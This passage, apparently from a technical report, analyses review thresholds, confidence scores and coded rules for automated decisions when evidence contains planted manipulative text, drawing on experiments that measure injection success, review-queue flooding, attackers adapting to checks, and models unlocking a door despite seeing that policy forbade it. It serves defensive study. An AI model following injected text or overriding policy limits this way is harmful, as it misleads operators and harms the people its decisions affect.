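$$1{,}980\,r > 119\,h + 25\,a$$

These conditions include only ordinary reviews. Once the check is in place, also counting the wrong decisions that either safeguard sends to a clerk changes the saving by fewer than ten reviews.

The check reduces the cost of loosening mainly by cutting the last term from 25*a* to 2.5*a*. Suppose a review costs $2, an honest error $10 and a manipulated decision $200. Loosening saves about $3,960 in reviews but, without the check, causes about $6,200 in losses, so the strict threshold is better. The check cuts those losses to about $1,570, which makes the loose threshold better.

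If an honest error costs $50 and everything else stays the same, loosening the threshold causes about $5,850 in losses even with the check, so the strict threshold is again less expensive. The two thresholds break even at about $32 per honest error. After adding the check, an operator who kept the strict threshold mainly for fear of expensive attacks can loosen it, but one who kept it because ordinary mistakes, such as wrongly cancelling an insurance policy, are expensive can loosen it very little.

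The $5 refund desk is an easy case, because no approval that passes its rules can cost more than $5. If the rates in the example held there, the 109 or so extra wrong refunds would cost at most $550, far less than the $3,960 cost of 1,980 reviews at $2 each. The company would refund the misread $4 charge without review and still save money.

### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

The cost condition compares two given thresholds. Chow's rejection rule, published in 1970, decides each case separately. In the general form given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a model should answer when the expected cost of its answer is below the cost of declining, and decline when it is above. If *q* is the probability that a decision is wrong and *L* is the cost of a wrong one, the system should act without review when:

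$$q < \frac{r}{L}$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a ratio of 0.2. At that ratio, the model should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

A check changes the rule because it stops some wrong decisions from taking effect. If a share *k* of the mistakes passes the check, the expected loss falls to *qkL* and the limit on *q* rises to *r*/(*kL*), ignoring the small cost of the cases the check sends to review. For honest errors in the example, *k* is 0.9, so a limit of 5% becomes about 5.6%. If every mistake were a manipulated decision, *k* would be 0.1 and the limit would rise tenfold. An operator who uses 0.1 for all cases will set the review threshold far too low.

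*Selective classification* is the study of models that may decline to answer. The automated share is called *coverage*, and the average loss among accepted answers is called *selective risk*. When every mistake counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at every level of coverage, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a classifier's entire performance profile. Sorting the example's ordinary cases by confidence gives three points on the curve.

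| Ordinary cases | Honest errors in the group | Error rate in the group | Error rate if the desk automates this group and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 70% | 89 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Next 20% | 119 | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Least confident 10% | 89 | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Loosening the threshold raises the average error rate from 1.3% to 2.3%, but the cases that move out of review are wrong 6% of the time. Under Chow's rule, the 6% is the rate to compare with *r*/*L*, because the decisions already automated don't change.

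The table also shows diminishing returns. Reviewing the least confident tenth finds nine honest errors per 100 cases, and reviewing the next fifth finds six. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's general result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. At the best setting, one more review prevents as much expected loss as it adds.

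Many operators can't quantify the loss from an error. They can instead set a maximum error rate and automate as much as it allows, or set a minimum automated share and minimize the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts the cases with the lowest expected loss up to some cutoff. A desk with a fixed number of clerks is using the second approach, because it has to automate the cases they don't have time to review.

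### Confidence scores in practice

Chow's rule uses the true probability of a mistake, but an operator has only a model's estimate of it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn against the rule when the scores are estimated from data. They recommend deriving the threshold from the costs and the measured rates of right and wrong answers.

A system can use several thresholds when confidence is less reliable, or mistakes are more serious, in some kinds of case than in others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer. A refund desk could keep a strict threshold for the refund type, which only the model can read, and rely on billing for the amount. But each extra threshold needs its own labelled cases.

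Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. A model that is right 81% of the time and reports 0.81 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found something close to this in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, where a small model asked to rate 10,705 of its own answers used only eight different values.

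*Trace2Policy* (2026) reports another weak confidence score, from a rule-based system that decides appeals. The system had "high" confidence in 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. Reviewing every case below "high" would have meant reading 44 of the 139 cases to find 13 of the 36 mistakes. A random sample of 44 cases would have included about 11 mistakes.

Code should account for how bad each kind of error is, after the model has given its probability. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four model reviewers how likely code patches were to fail. They then stated in the prompt that accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and gave the resulting cutoff of 9.1%. The reported probabilities changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the patches and the evidence were the same. For one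 of the four reviewers, the change wasn't clearly larger than the variation between identical requests.

Losses fell for all four models when the 9.1% cutoff was applied in code to the probabilities they had given under equal costs, but this still didn't produce a useful system. When Kudum and colleagues collected the probabilities without mentioning costs and combined them with a separate model's score, the code rejected every patch at that cutoff. Half the patches in the test were bad, and none of the good ones could be identified from the scores with enough certainty.

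The operator should also choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and test it on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. It also gives the number of error-free cases needed to show that an error rate is at most η, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong:

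$$n \ge \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\eta)}$$

With α at 5%, showing that at most 1% of automated decisions are wrong takes 299 independent cases with no errors, and showing that at most 0.1% are wrong takes 2,995. A desk that sees 100 attacks a month would need about 30 months to test its check on 2,995 attacks.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

The example assumed that the check never stops a correct decision. Suppose it stops 2% of the 9,603 correct ordinary decisions, or about 192. Some of these would already be in the review queue. If false alarms are equally common at every confidence level, they add about 137 reviews under the strict threshold and 174 under the loose one. Loosening the threshold then saves about 1,940 reviews instead of 1,980.

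A mistake must pass every safeguard to do harm, but each extra safeguard also adds to the review burden because any one of them can delay a correct decision. If the check stopped 20% of correct decisions, it would add about 1,740 reviews under the loose threshold, leaving the clerks with nearly as much to read as under the strict threshold alone.

Clerks also miss some of the errors in the cases they review. If they miss 20% at either setting, loosening the threshold adds 86 honest errors instead of 107, because clerks were already missing some of those errors under the strict threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes losses from missed errors in its cost formula, along with the price of review and a limit on how many cases reviewers can handle.

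Long queues may make reviewers less careful. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research on alarm fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings when there are too many. Suppose the clerks miss 40% of errors in the long queue and only 10% in the short one. With the check in place, the strict threshold then passes 167 honest errors and the loose one 198, so the gap shrinks from 107 to 31. It would close if clerks missed about 54% of the errors in the long queue. Audits would be needed to measure how accurate real reviewers are.

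Reviewers' accuracy also affects how to read published catch rates. Counting every referral to a person as a catch is correct only if reviewers miss nothing. One of Yang's checkers referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% with referrals counted as catches and 9.8% without, and the choice of counting method reversed five of the study's conclusions.

### Changing attack rates and attackers who adapt

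The attack rate determines whether the two changes together look like an improvement. The next table shows the total number of wrong decisions that get through at different attack rates, with every other rate kept the same as in the example.

| Manipulated decisions per 10,000 cases | Strict threshold alone | Loose threshold with check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 190 |
| 100 | 149 | 196 |
| 500 | 386 | 222 |
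| 5,000 | 3,045 | 520 |

The totals are equal at about 189 manipulated decisions per 10,000 cases. In a security test where half the cases are attacks, the changes would cut wrong decisions by 83%, but at a desk with ten attacks a month they would roughly double the number. The table counts each mistake equally, so an operator who faces few but very expensive attacks would still need the cost condition.

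Attackers can also lower the check's catch rate. If they learn the limit and keep their requests below it, the check might stop only 10% of manipulated decisions, the same share as for honest errors. With the check, 54 manipulated decisions would then pass at the strict threshold and 76.5 at the loose one, so loosening would add 22.5 instead of 2.5, almost as many as without any check. Yang's attacks didn't adapt to the safeguards, and he warns operators not to rely on the near-independence of rules and checkers to stop an attacker who targets what both miss.

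Text that raises the model's confidence would weaken both thresholds. Experiments can measure this effect directly. Planted text can also overload the review queue. If it pushed 2,000 more correct decisions below the strict threshold, the clerks would have about 5,000 cases to read instead of 3,000. If the desk responded by loosening the threshold, it would let more ordinary errors through, even if the check stopped every attack.

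## Experiments on review thresholds when inputs are manipulated

The arithmetic used assumed pass rates for manipulated decisions of 60% at a strict review threshold and 85% at a loose one. Controlled experiments can measure such rates by giving a model the same case with and without text added to the evidence. The gates in these experiments contain no policy rules, so they rely on the model's confidence or on asking the model again.

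### Jev behind a 0.8 threshold

JevAdvBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, has 862 questions in 71 scenarios, such as support triage and content moderation, and 5,586 manipulated versions of those questions. An automated review kept a manipulated version only if the correct answer hadn't changed. To test a 0.8 threshold, the team used the questions that Jev had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8 before any manipulation. A desk with this threshold would have carried out all of these decisions without review. The team left out yes-or-no questions, for which Jev reports no separate confidence.

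When Jev received the unaltered questions again, 99.4% of its answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong. With the manipulated versions, 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. Of 1,000 manipulated requests, the desk would therefore carry out 587 decisions, 138 of them wrongly, and send 413 to a person.

A threshold of 0.99 reduced the error rate among automated decisions to 7.9%, but the share of decisions that were automated fell to 37.7%. About 30 in 1,000 manipulated requests would still lead to a wrong automated decision. The comparison is slightly uneven because the stricter test covers only questions that Jev had first answered with at least 0.99 confidence.

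The 23.5% is an average over twelve kinds of manipulation. For the three most effective, between 82% and 98% of the decisions that cleared the 0.8 threshold were wrong, while for two others none were. The average understates the risk from a determined attacker, who would choose a method that works.

The same threshold also gave different results on other models when they received the manipulated requests built for Jev. Kev-4B automated 51.0% of these requests and got 4.8% of the automated ones wrong, while Decider-4B automated 78.5% and got 42.5% wrong. As example limits, Hu and colleagues required that at most 10% of manipulated requests end in a wrong automated action and that at least 60% stay automated. Only CLM met both limits, and it answered barely half of the unaltered questions correctly.

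Hu and colleagues also tried one manipulated request on Agentgateway, an open-source program that screens messages before they reach a language model. Its Jev filter rejects a message that scores 2 or more on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and no person reviews the result. The original message scored 2.5, and the filter rejected it in all three trials. With added text, it scored 1.8 on average, and the filter let it through all three times.

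### Why a stricter threshold can concentrate errors

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, gave decision models 1,440 synthetic browser tasks. In each task, the model must read records on a page and click the button with the right answer to a calculation. Every task has a clean version and two manipulated versions, A and B. The records, buttons and correct answer are the same in every version, and only the text added to the evidence differs.

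The table gives the results for Jev 1.13. The thresholds apply to the probability of the top answer. The same threshold would be stricter if applied to TypeSafe's rescaled confidence. With two buttons, for example, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a confidence of 0.6.

| Version | Decisions kept at 0.8 | Wrong among them | Decisions kept at 0.95 | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) |
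| Text A | 924 | 696 (75.3%) | 484 | 464 (95.9%) |
| Text B | 700 | 586 (83.7%) | 350 | 317 (90.6%) |

On clean tasks, the stricter threshold lowers the error rate among the decisions it keeps. On manipulated tasks, it raises the rate. With text A, moving to 0.95 keeps two thirds of the wrong decisions (464 of 696) but only 9% of the correct ones (20 of 228). In general, if *e* is the error rate before the change, and the stricter threshold keeps a fraction *w* of the wrong decisions and *c* of the correct ones, the new error rate is:

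$$e' = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,c}$$

This is higher than *e* whenever *w* is larger than *c*. Manipulation can make *w* larger than *c* because the added text usually lowers the probability of the right answer even when the model still chooses it. Li and colleagues found that, among the tasks each of four models had answered correctly on the clean page, the probability of the right answer fell in 87% to 99%, depending on the model and the text. The remaining correct decisions therefore often had low probabilities, while many of the wrong ones had high probabilities. With text A, Jev 1.13 was right on 36.8% of tasks, but the average probability of its top answer was 83.4%.

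The stricter threshold still prevents losses. With text A, it sends 440 more decisions to review, and more than half of them (232) are wrong. On clean tasks, it sends 160 more to review, and seven are wrong.

In JevAdvBench, a stricter threshold lowered the error rate instead. That benchmark pools strong and weak manipulations and starts from correct, confident answers, whereas Li and colleagues counted every task. These differences may explain the disagreement, though neither experiment isolates the cause.

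An operator doesn't know which cases are manipulated, so it has to use one threshold for all of them. Suppose 100 of a desk's 10,000 cases contain text A, and Jev 1.13 performs as it did on these tasks. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 would avoid about 1,130 reviews, but wrong decisions caused by manipulation would rise from 32 to 48, and ordinary errors would rise from 14 to 62. If the desk also added a check that stopped every manipulated decision but no ordinary errors, there would be 62 wrong decisions at 0.8, compared with 46 at 0.95 without the check.

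Models differ in how often their wrong decisions clear a threshold. The next table covers tasks that each model had answered correctly on the clean page. It shows what share of the wrong answers given after the text was added had a probability of at least 0.8.

| Model | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 75% | 67% |
| Jev 1.14 | 48% | 68% |
| OpenAI's Luna Decisions | 61% | 16% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 85% | 68% |

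A threshold of 0.8 would have stopped most of the wrong decisions that text B caused in Luna Decisions, but few of those that text A caused in Microsoft Decision-1. Only nine of Jev 1.13's 75 errors on clean pages (12%) reached 0.8. For that model, the threshold was much better at catching ordinary errors than manipulated decisions.

### Failed attacks in the review queue

An attack that fails to change the model's answer can still make the operator review the task. With text A, Jev 1.13 gave the right answer on 530 tasks, but its probability was below 0.8 on 302 of them. With text B, it was right on 527 tasks and its probability was below 0.8 on 413 of them. The whole review queue grew from 189 tasks on clean pages to 516 with text A and 740 with text B.

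Clerks might not notice anything unusual about the cases themselves. On clean pages, 35% of the decisions below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 41% and 44% with the added texts. The clerks would overturn a slightly larger share of decisions than usual, in a queue about three or four times as long.

One manipulation in JevAdvBench changed Jev's answer on only 21% of the questions it had answered correctly, but pushed 55% of the previously confident answers below the 0.8 threshold. Hu and colleagues list this effect, *review-queue flooding*, as an attacker's goal. Fewer than 2% of the answers that stayed above the threshold were wrong, so an operator who looked only at automated mistakes would have considered the attack harmless.

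On average across the twelve manipulations, 1,000 manipulated requests would add about 407 cases to the queue. A company could hire more clerks or limit requests per sender instead of loosening the threshold, which would let more honest errors through.

### Whether a stated probability describes the case or the policy

The operator's own wording can also change a model's stated probability. In the code-review experiment by Kudum and colleagues, stating a tenfold penalty for accepting a bad patch, along with the matching cutoff, changed four reviewers' probabilities although the evidence stayed the same. They collected 15,792 responses on 720 patches, one that passed its tests and one that failed for each of 360 software issues.

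If the number described only the patch, the two answers would agree apart from random variation. They agreed exactly in 31% of pairs for one reviewer and in about 10% for the other three. To check that the models could respond sensibly to relevant information, Kudum and colleagues also lowered the stated share of bad patches from 50% to 10%. As expected, the estimated chance of failure fell, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

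In a smaller set of matched cases, three of the four reviewers gave failure probabilities that were 7 to 10 points lower on average when the penalty was higher. This made a bad patch look safer even though accepting it carried a larger penalty. The fourth reviewer's average hardly changed. Mistral's model gave the cutoff as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases when the prompt contained that number, and in none of 80 matched cases when it didn't. The experiment can't show whether the model copied the number or settled on rejection first and then reported a probability to match.

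The high penalty also made the reviewers' own decisions worse. Their loss was between 1.4 and 3.7 units per issue, while rejecting every patch would have given a loss of 1. Applying the cutoff in code to the equal-cost probabilities gave a loss of between 1.0 and 1.1.

For three of the four reviewers, the stated probability depended partly on the policy, while the change in DeepSeek's probability could be due to chance. Because the prompts changed the cost and the cutoff together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The reviewers were general language models, so a typed decision model might behave differently. Even so, a refund desk has little reason to mention its review threshold in the prompt. If it does, editing the threshold may also change the confidence that the software compares with it.

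### Asking again without low-trust sources

Some instructions help. When Li and colleagues told Jev 1.13 to ignore all external information, the share of manipulated tasks on which it chose the attacker's answer fell from 62% to 10%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean pages. With the same instruction, Luna Decisions still chose the attacker's answer on 42% of manipulated tasks. Telling the models to weigh external information carefully made text B more effective against three of the four models. Brief reasoning worked better on a sample of 48 tasks. GPT-6 Luna, using about 30 tokens of reasoning per answer, got 96% of the manipulated inputs right, compared with 39% for Luna Decisions, which has the same base model. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

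A gate can instead remove the doubtful text and query the model again. Wu, Chang and Yan (2026), in *Poisoned into Action*, tested this on 20 synthetic tasks, ten about releasing documents and ten about responding to security incidents. For each task, a search program selected passages from a document collection, and Jev 1.13 read them and picked an action. Another program carried out that action on isolated test files without access to the right answer, and a separate evaluator checked the result. The study ran each task three times in every condition and used 1,659 calls to Jev in total.

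The gate relies on an operator-maintained list of who supplied each document. For each low-trust source among the selected passages, it removes all of that source's documents, repeats the search and queries Jev again. It allows the original action only if Jev chooses the same action every time. Each row of the table covers 60 runs.

| Evidence and gate | Correct action carried out | Wrong action carried out | Nothing carried out |
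|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no gate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, original gate | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean, repaired gate | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Manipulated, no gate | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulated, original gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Manipulated, repaired gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |

Without the gate, the manipulation caused one wrong action in 60 runs, which left an urgent incident in the ordinary investigation queue. The gate stopped that action, but it also withheld 10 correct actions in the manipulated runs and 16 in the clean ones.

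Twelve of the 16 clean refusals came from a mistake in the gate's logic. On four tasks, the selected passages included nothing from a low-trust source, so the gate had nothing to remove and no second answer to compare. The original rule required at least one comparison, so the gate refused. Wu and colleagues changed the rule to let the action proceed when the list shows no low-trust source. Applying the new rule to the recorded answers, without calling Jev again, restored all twelve actions. The results of the manipulated runs didn't change, because those runs all contained something for the gate to remove.

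Refusing everything would also have stopped the wrong action, so Wu and colleagues compared the original gate with confidence thresholds that let through the same 44 clean runs. On the manipulated evidence, a threshold of 0.82 on the top probability and one of 0.73 on Jev's confidence each allowed 46 correct actions and no wrong ones, while the gate allowed 49 correct actions. Three more actions out of 60 is a small advantage for a method that needs extra model calls, and they chose the thresholds afterwards from the same clean runs. They didn't match thresholds to the repaired gate, which lets through 56 clean runs.

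The one wrong action was also easy to catch. In another condition, the added text caused five more wrong actions. Jev's confidence in all six was between 0.19 and 0.29, so even a very loose threshold would have stopped them. The study didn't run the gate on the condition with five errors, and it can't show how the gate would handle the confident mistakes that Li and colleagues found.

Supplying the correct reference document made a larger difference than the gate. In a separate test with misleading text in the evidence, Jev took the wrong action in 119 of 120 runs without the document and in 55 with it. When harmless text replaced the misleading text, the document cut wrong actions from 60 to none. It therefore reduced both ordinary errors and manipulated decisions, which neither a source gate nor a check on the answer's fields can be expected to do.

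### A decision that outside comments can't change

The gate by Wu and colleagues withholds an action when the answers disagree. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) propose a stricter design, the Provenance Gate, for cases that consist of a trusted record followed by comments. The operator labels each comment as authorised or unauthorised. The model decides from the record and the authorised comments alone, and the gate uses that decision whatever the unauthorised comments contain. If those comments would have changed the outcome, the gate reports the attempt.

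With *s* for the record, *A* for the authorised comments, *q* for the question and *M* for the model, the trusted decision is:

$$d_T = M(s, A; q)$$

The unauthorised comments don't appear in this expression, so no wording in them can change the decision. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the model gives the same answer to identical requests, which is only approximately true of Jev. The guarantee also covers the review queue. The gate refers a case to a person when the trusted answer is on the boundary between two decisions, or when an authorised comment changes the decision and seems to alter the rule rather than the facts. Neither condition depends on the unauthorised comments, so outsiders can't flood the queue by adding them.

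Wang and colleagues used added comments to change 75 of 216 correct decisions by Jev, then replayed those 75 cases through several defences. The Provenance Gate blocked all 75. A confidence gate set at 0.8, with a separate band for yes-or-no questions, blocked 48, but it also sent 56 of the 216 correct clean decisions (26%) to a person. On a smaller set of tasks, when the attack could adapt to the confidence gate, the gate reduced successful attacks only from 21 to 13.

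On clean cases with no new comments, the Provenance Gate does not change decisions and needs no extra call. With authorised comments, it needs at most one extra call. Its drawback is that it can wrongly stop legitimate updates. In a test with 18 records, the gate stopped none of the authorised changes for Jev and three other models, 6% for a fifth, and 45.5% for kev-0.8B, the smallest version of the Kev model. The gate can therefore create much more work with a weak model, because it relies on that model to determine whether an authorised comment changes the facts or the rule. An outsider's correction of a genuine mistake also has no effect unless an authorised reviewer confirms it.

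The gate returns whatever the model decides from the trusted evidence, so it can't correct mistakes the model makes in reading that evidence. In the same test, kev-9B followed none of the manipulations and the gate stopped none of its authorised changes, yet its final accuracy was 75%. Most of the remaining errors were probably the model's own.

A refund desk would struggle to use this defence for its main decision. The customer's email is untrusted, but without it the model would have no request to decide. The gate would suit a later stage better, such as a disputed refund where the company has already established the facts and other people add comments.

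### From test tasks to a working desk

Synthetic tasks have exact answers, and researchers can run the same task with and without the added text, so it is fairly clear that the text caused the change in results. These experiments also contain hundreds of well-documented failures, and one is enough to refute the claim that high confidence guarantees a correct decision.

These experiments can't establish how often attacks would succeed at a particular company. Hu and colleagues searched repeatedly for manipulations that worked against Jev. On a sample of questions, one attempt changed 13% of correct decisions and the full search changed 43%, so the success rate depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. It also depends on who decides that the correct answer hasn't changed. Counting every version discarded in JevAdvBench's review as a failed attack would lower the overall success rate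 from 46% to 32%.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next either. All four attack experiments tested Jev 1.13. When Li and colleagues moved to Jev 1.14, text A's success rate fell from 62% to 19%, while text B's rose from 61% to 71%. An operator who had tested only text A would have thought the newer version much safer.

Small samples give poor estimates of how often rare errors occur. The gate by Wu and colleagues allowed no wrong actions on 20 manipulated tasks. If we treat those tasks as independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Each task was repeated three times, but that didn't add new tasks, and all 20 came from two templates, one for document release and one for incident response.

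The experiments are least informative about ordinary errors, which the model makes without any manipulation. JevAdvBench's threshold test and the attacks by Wang and colleagues both start from decisions that the model got right, so they exclude these errors. Li and colleagues included them, but their clean tasks are short calculations, on which Jev 1.13 made only 75 mistakes. A desk that wants to know which errors a looser threshold would let through would need to label a sample of its own customers' emails, including ones that the model answered with high confidence.

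## Experiments on rules enforced in code

Other experiments tested hard rules, which apply regardless of the model's confidence. The rules prevented many wrong decisions, including some that no attacker had caused. They worked best when the model had the right facts but misapplied the policy. Some rules also stopped a large share of correct decisions.

### Coded gates in banking decisions

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compares a written policy with coded rules. The Llama 3.1 70B model was given 300 synthetic banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, and could approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline each one. The text-only version included the policy in the model's instructions. The coded version added a program that applied eight gates to the fields of each case, which include a risk score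 and a completeness score, both from 0 to 1, and five possible regulatory flags.

| Condition | Decision the gate imposes |
|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Risk above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| Completeness below 0.15 | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
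| At least two severe flags and risk above 0.6 | Decline |
| Completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 |

The first seven gates run before the program calls the model, so the model never decides those cases. The last gate overrides the model's answer.

The gates decided 32.7% of the cases. Accuracy rose from 42.2% in the text-only version to 90.9% in the coded one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.433 to 0.884.

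The paper attributes the improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model, but the gates can't explain all of the gain in accuracy. Even if the model would have got every gated case wrong, the gates would account for only 32.7 of the 48.7 percentage points gained, so at least 16 points came from cases that the model still decided. For those cases, the coded version also made the model produce three candidate decisions before one was chosen, and it rejected arguments that were too short or repetitive. None of the follow-up tests removed the whole set of gates, so their contribution remains unclear.

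The marking also favoured code, because scoring rules determined the right answers from the same kinds of field that the gates use. For example, the right answer for a risk above 0.85 was "decline". A real bank has no such answer key for its difficult cases.

The coded version did much worse when information was missing. In one condition, the researchers cut each completeness score to between 30% and 70% of its original value and removed one or two flags. Accuracy fell to 38.8% with the gates and 33.1% without them. One likely cause is that cases that had lost their sanctions flag passed the sanctions gate. Another is that the gates deferred too many cases. Average completeness was 0.52 before the cut, so a typical case dropped below the limit of 0.3 and was deferred. The answer key dated from before the cut, so it counted many of these deferrals as mistakes. A bank might well prefer to defer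 an incomplete file, but its staff would then have to find the missing documents.

Those staff would also depend on the explanation given with each deferral. In the text-only version, 27.3% of deferrals failed a basic test of whether they named details of the case and explained what prevented a decision. In the coded version, 7.4% failed, mainly because the gates fill in a template that the study scores as perfect. About 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote itself still failed.

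Wording still mattered. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk without changing the numbers, 33.3% of decisions changed in the text-only version and 26.0% in the coded one. The gates don't depend on wording, so the changes in the coded version must have come from the cases left to the model, about 39% of which changed. Some of that may be random variation, because the coded version samples its candidate decisions. Even so, someone who can influence how a case is written up could still try to sway the decision in the two thirds of cases left to the model.

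### Exact conditions and near misses

A second experiment measured false alarms directly. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a smart home in which one software agent asks another to unlock the front door. The policy has seven conditions. The first four require a permission that comes from the home's main agent, names the sender, covers this action and matches the current version of the home's records. The other three require that a phone, camera or door button detected the resident, that this happened less than 30 seconds ago, and that the home isn't in vacation or lockdown mode.

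The team tested four families of freely downloadable models in six configurations. Each configuration received 120 requests that the policy forbids and 60 that it permits.

| Safeguard | Forbidden requests carried out | Permitted requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.1% | 0.8% |
| One-sentence rule: confirm that the resident is home | 90.8% | 3.6% |
| Full policy in prose | 25.4% | 17.2% |
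| Separate model checker | 17.8% | 8.6% |
| Policy compiled into code | 0% | 0% |

Results for both prose and the model checker varied widely around their averages. With the full policy in its instructions, one model still unlocked the door for 88.3% of the forbidden requests, while the lowest rate for any model was 6.7%. The checker's rate of wrongful approvals ranged from 2.5% to 47.5%, and one configuration that approved few forbidden requests also refused 40% of the permitted ones.

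Half of the forbidden requests included a false assurance, such as a claim that someone had confirmed the resident's presence. These assurances made little difference once the models had the full policy. The models carried out 95 of the 360 requests with an assurance and 88 of the 360 without one. In 177 of these 183 cases, the model had looked up the state of the home, seen the value that made unlocking the door a violation, and unlocked it anyway.

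The earlier arithmetic assumed that the check stops only a tenth of ordinary errors, which suits a desk where the model misreads emails. If the model often has the right facts but misapplies the limits, a rule enforced in code can stop a much larger share. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of error its model makes before deciding how much review a check can replace.

Many of the wrongful unlocks involved a *near miss*, a value that resembles a permitted one without matching it. Examples are "Phone" where the policy lists "phone", a permission for "unlock(\*)" in place of one for the front door, and a presence reading that is 31 seconds old. With the policy in prose, the models accepted:

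| Difference from a permitted value | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69% |
| An extra space or character | 50% |
| A wildcard, a shortened name or something similar | 43% |
| A reading one or two seconds too old | 33% |
| A clearly different value | 14% |

Four of the six configurations accepted no clearly different values. The model checkers showed the same pattern, accepting near misses three to five times as often as clearly different values.

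Some near misses are more dangerous than others. A reading that is 31 seconds old is almost as good evidence that the resident is home as one that is 29 seconds old. A permission made out to "manager" is more worrying, because it could belong to a different agent from "manager_agent". Code that compares values exactly refuses both, which is correct under this policy but can also cause false alarms. If a software update made the sensor report "Phone", the code would lock the resident out until somebody changed the policy or converted the names to lower case. Every permitted request in the experiment used the listed values exactly, so the experiment couldn't detect such false alarms, and the 0% in the last column of the first table applies only to clean data.

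In a broader test, Zhan and colleagues wrote five policies for locks, a garage entrance, a siren and a camera, and generated 682 requests that broke them and 150 that complied. The code refused all 682 and allowed all 150, taking about a millisecond for each. When a policy consists only of conditions on recorded fields, as policies in synthetic benchmarks often do, a deterministic rule can decide every case correctly. The model that wrongly unlocked the door most often under the prose policy still turned all five policies into correct code at its first attempt.

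The test generated its violations from the conditions in each policy, so it couldn't show whether a condition was missing. To see the effect of missing conditions, the team kept only the four conditions on permissions. The code then admitted all 24 requests in which the presence reading was too old or came from an unapproved source. Even under the complete policy, a thief who holds the resident's stolen phone near the door can produce a fresh reading from an approved source, so every field would satisfy the policy although nobody was home.

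### Blocking more by reviewing more

Rules can also block decisions that turn out to be harmless, which may be an acceptable tradeoff. *ShadowBench-MCP* (Al-Masri and Yang, 2026) tests whether phrases such as "use the fastest path" or "skip slow validation" make a model drop safety steps from a legitimate task. One model, Qwen3-32B, chose tools for six kinds of work, including patching vulnerable software and exporting financial data. The researchers compared its choices for 48 requests with such phrases added to its choices for the original wording. In 14 comparisons, the pressure led to a riskier choice.

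They then tried two safeguards on the same 48 comparisons. Both flag risky choices before any tool runs.

| Safeguard | Risky choices blocked | Choices sent to review | Harmless choices sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus replay | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 0 of 34 |
| Policy-constrained routing | 14 of 14 (100%) | 21 of 48 (43.8%) | 7 of 34 |

Policy-constrained routing requires 13 more reviews than consensus replay and catches six more risky choices. If reviewers correct every mistake they see, the change is worthwhile when missing a risky choice is more than about 2.2 times as bad as having to do one more review.

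Policy-constrained routing would need many more reviews per risky choice caught in ordinary traffic, where few requests are risky. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests lead to a risky choice and the false-alarm rate stays at 7 in 34. Policy-constrained routing would then send about 214 requests to review to catch all 10. Consensus replay would catch about six. It raised no false alarms in the experiment, but 34 harmless choices are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, especially since the requests shared templates.

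Changing the instructions also helped. The model in these comparisons had been told to favour speed and low cost. When Al-Masri and Yang instead told it not to skip relevant safety steps, only 2 of 48 comparisons showed a riskier choice. Written policy did much better here than the one-sentence rule did on the door lock, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. An operator who has told a model to minimise cost could correct that instruction first, then measure how many risky choices remain for a rule enforced in code to block.

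### Acceptance rules with no attacker

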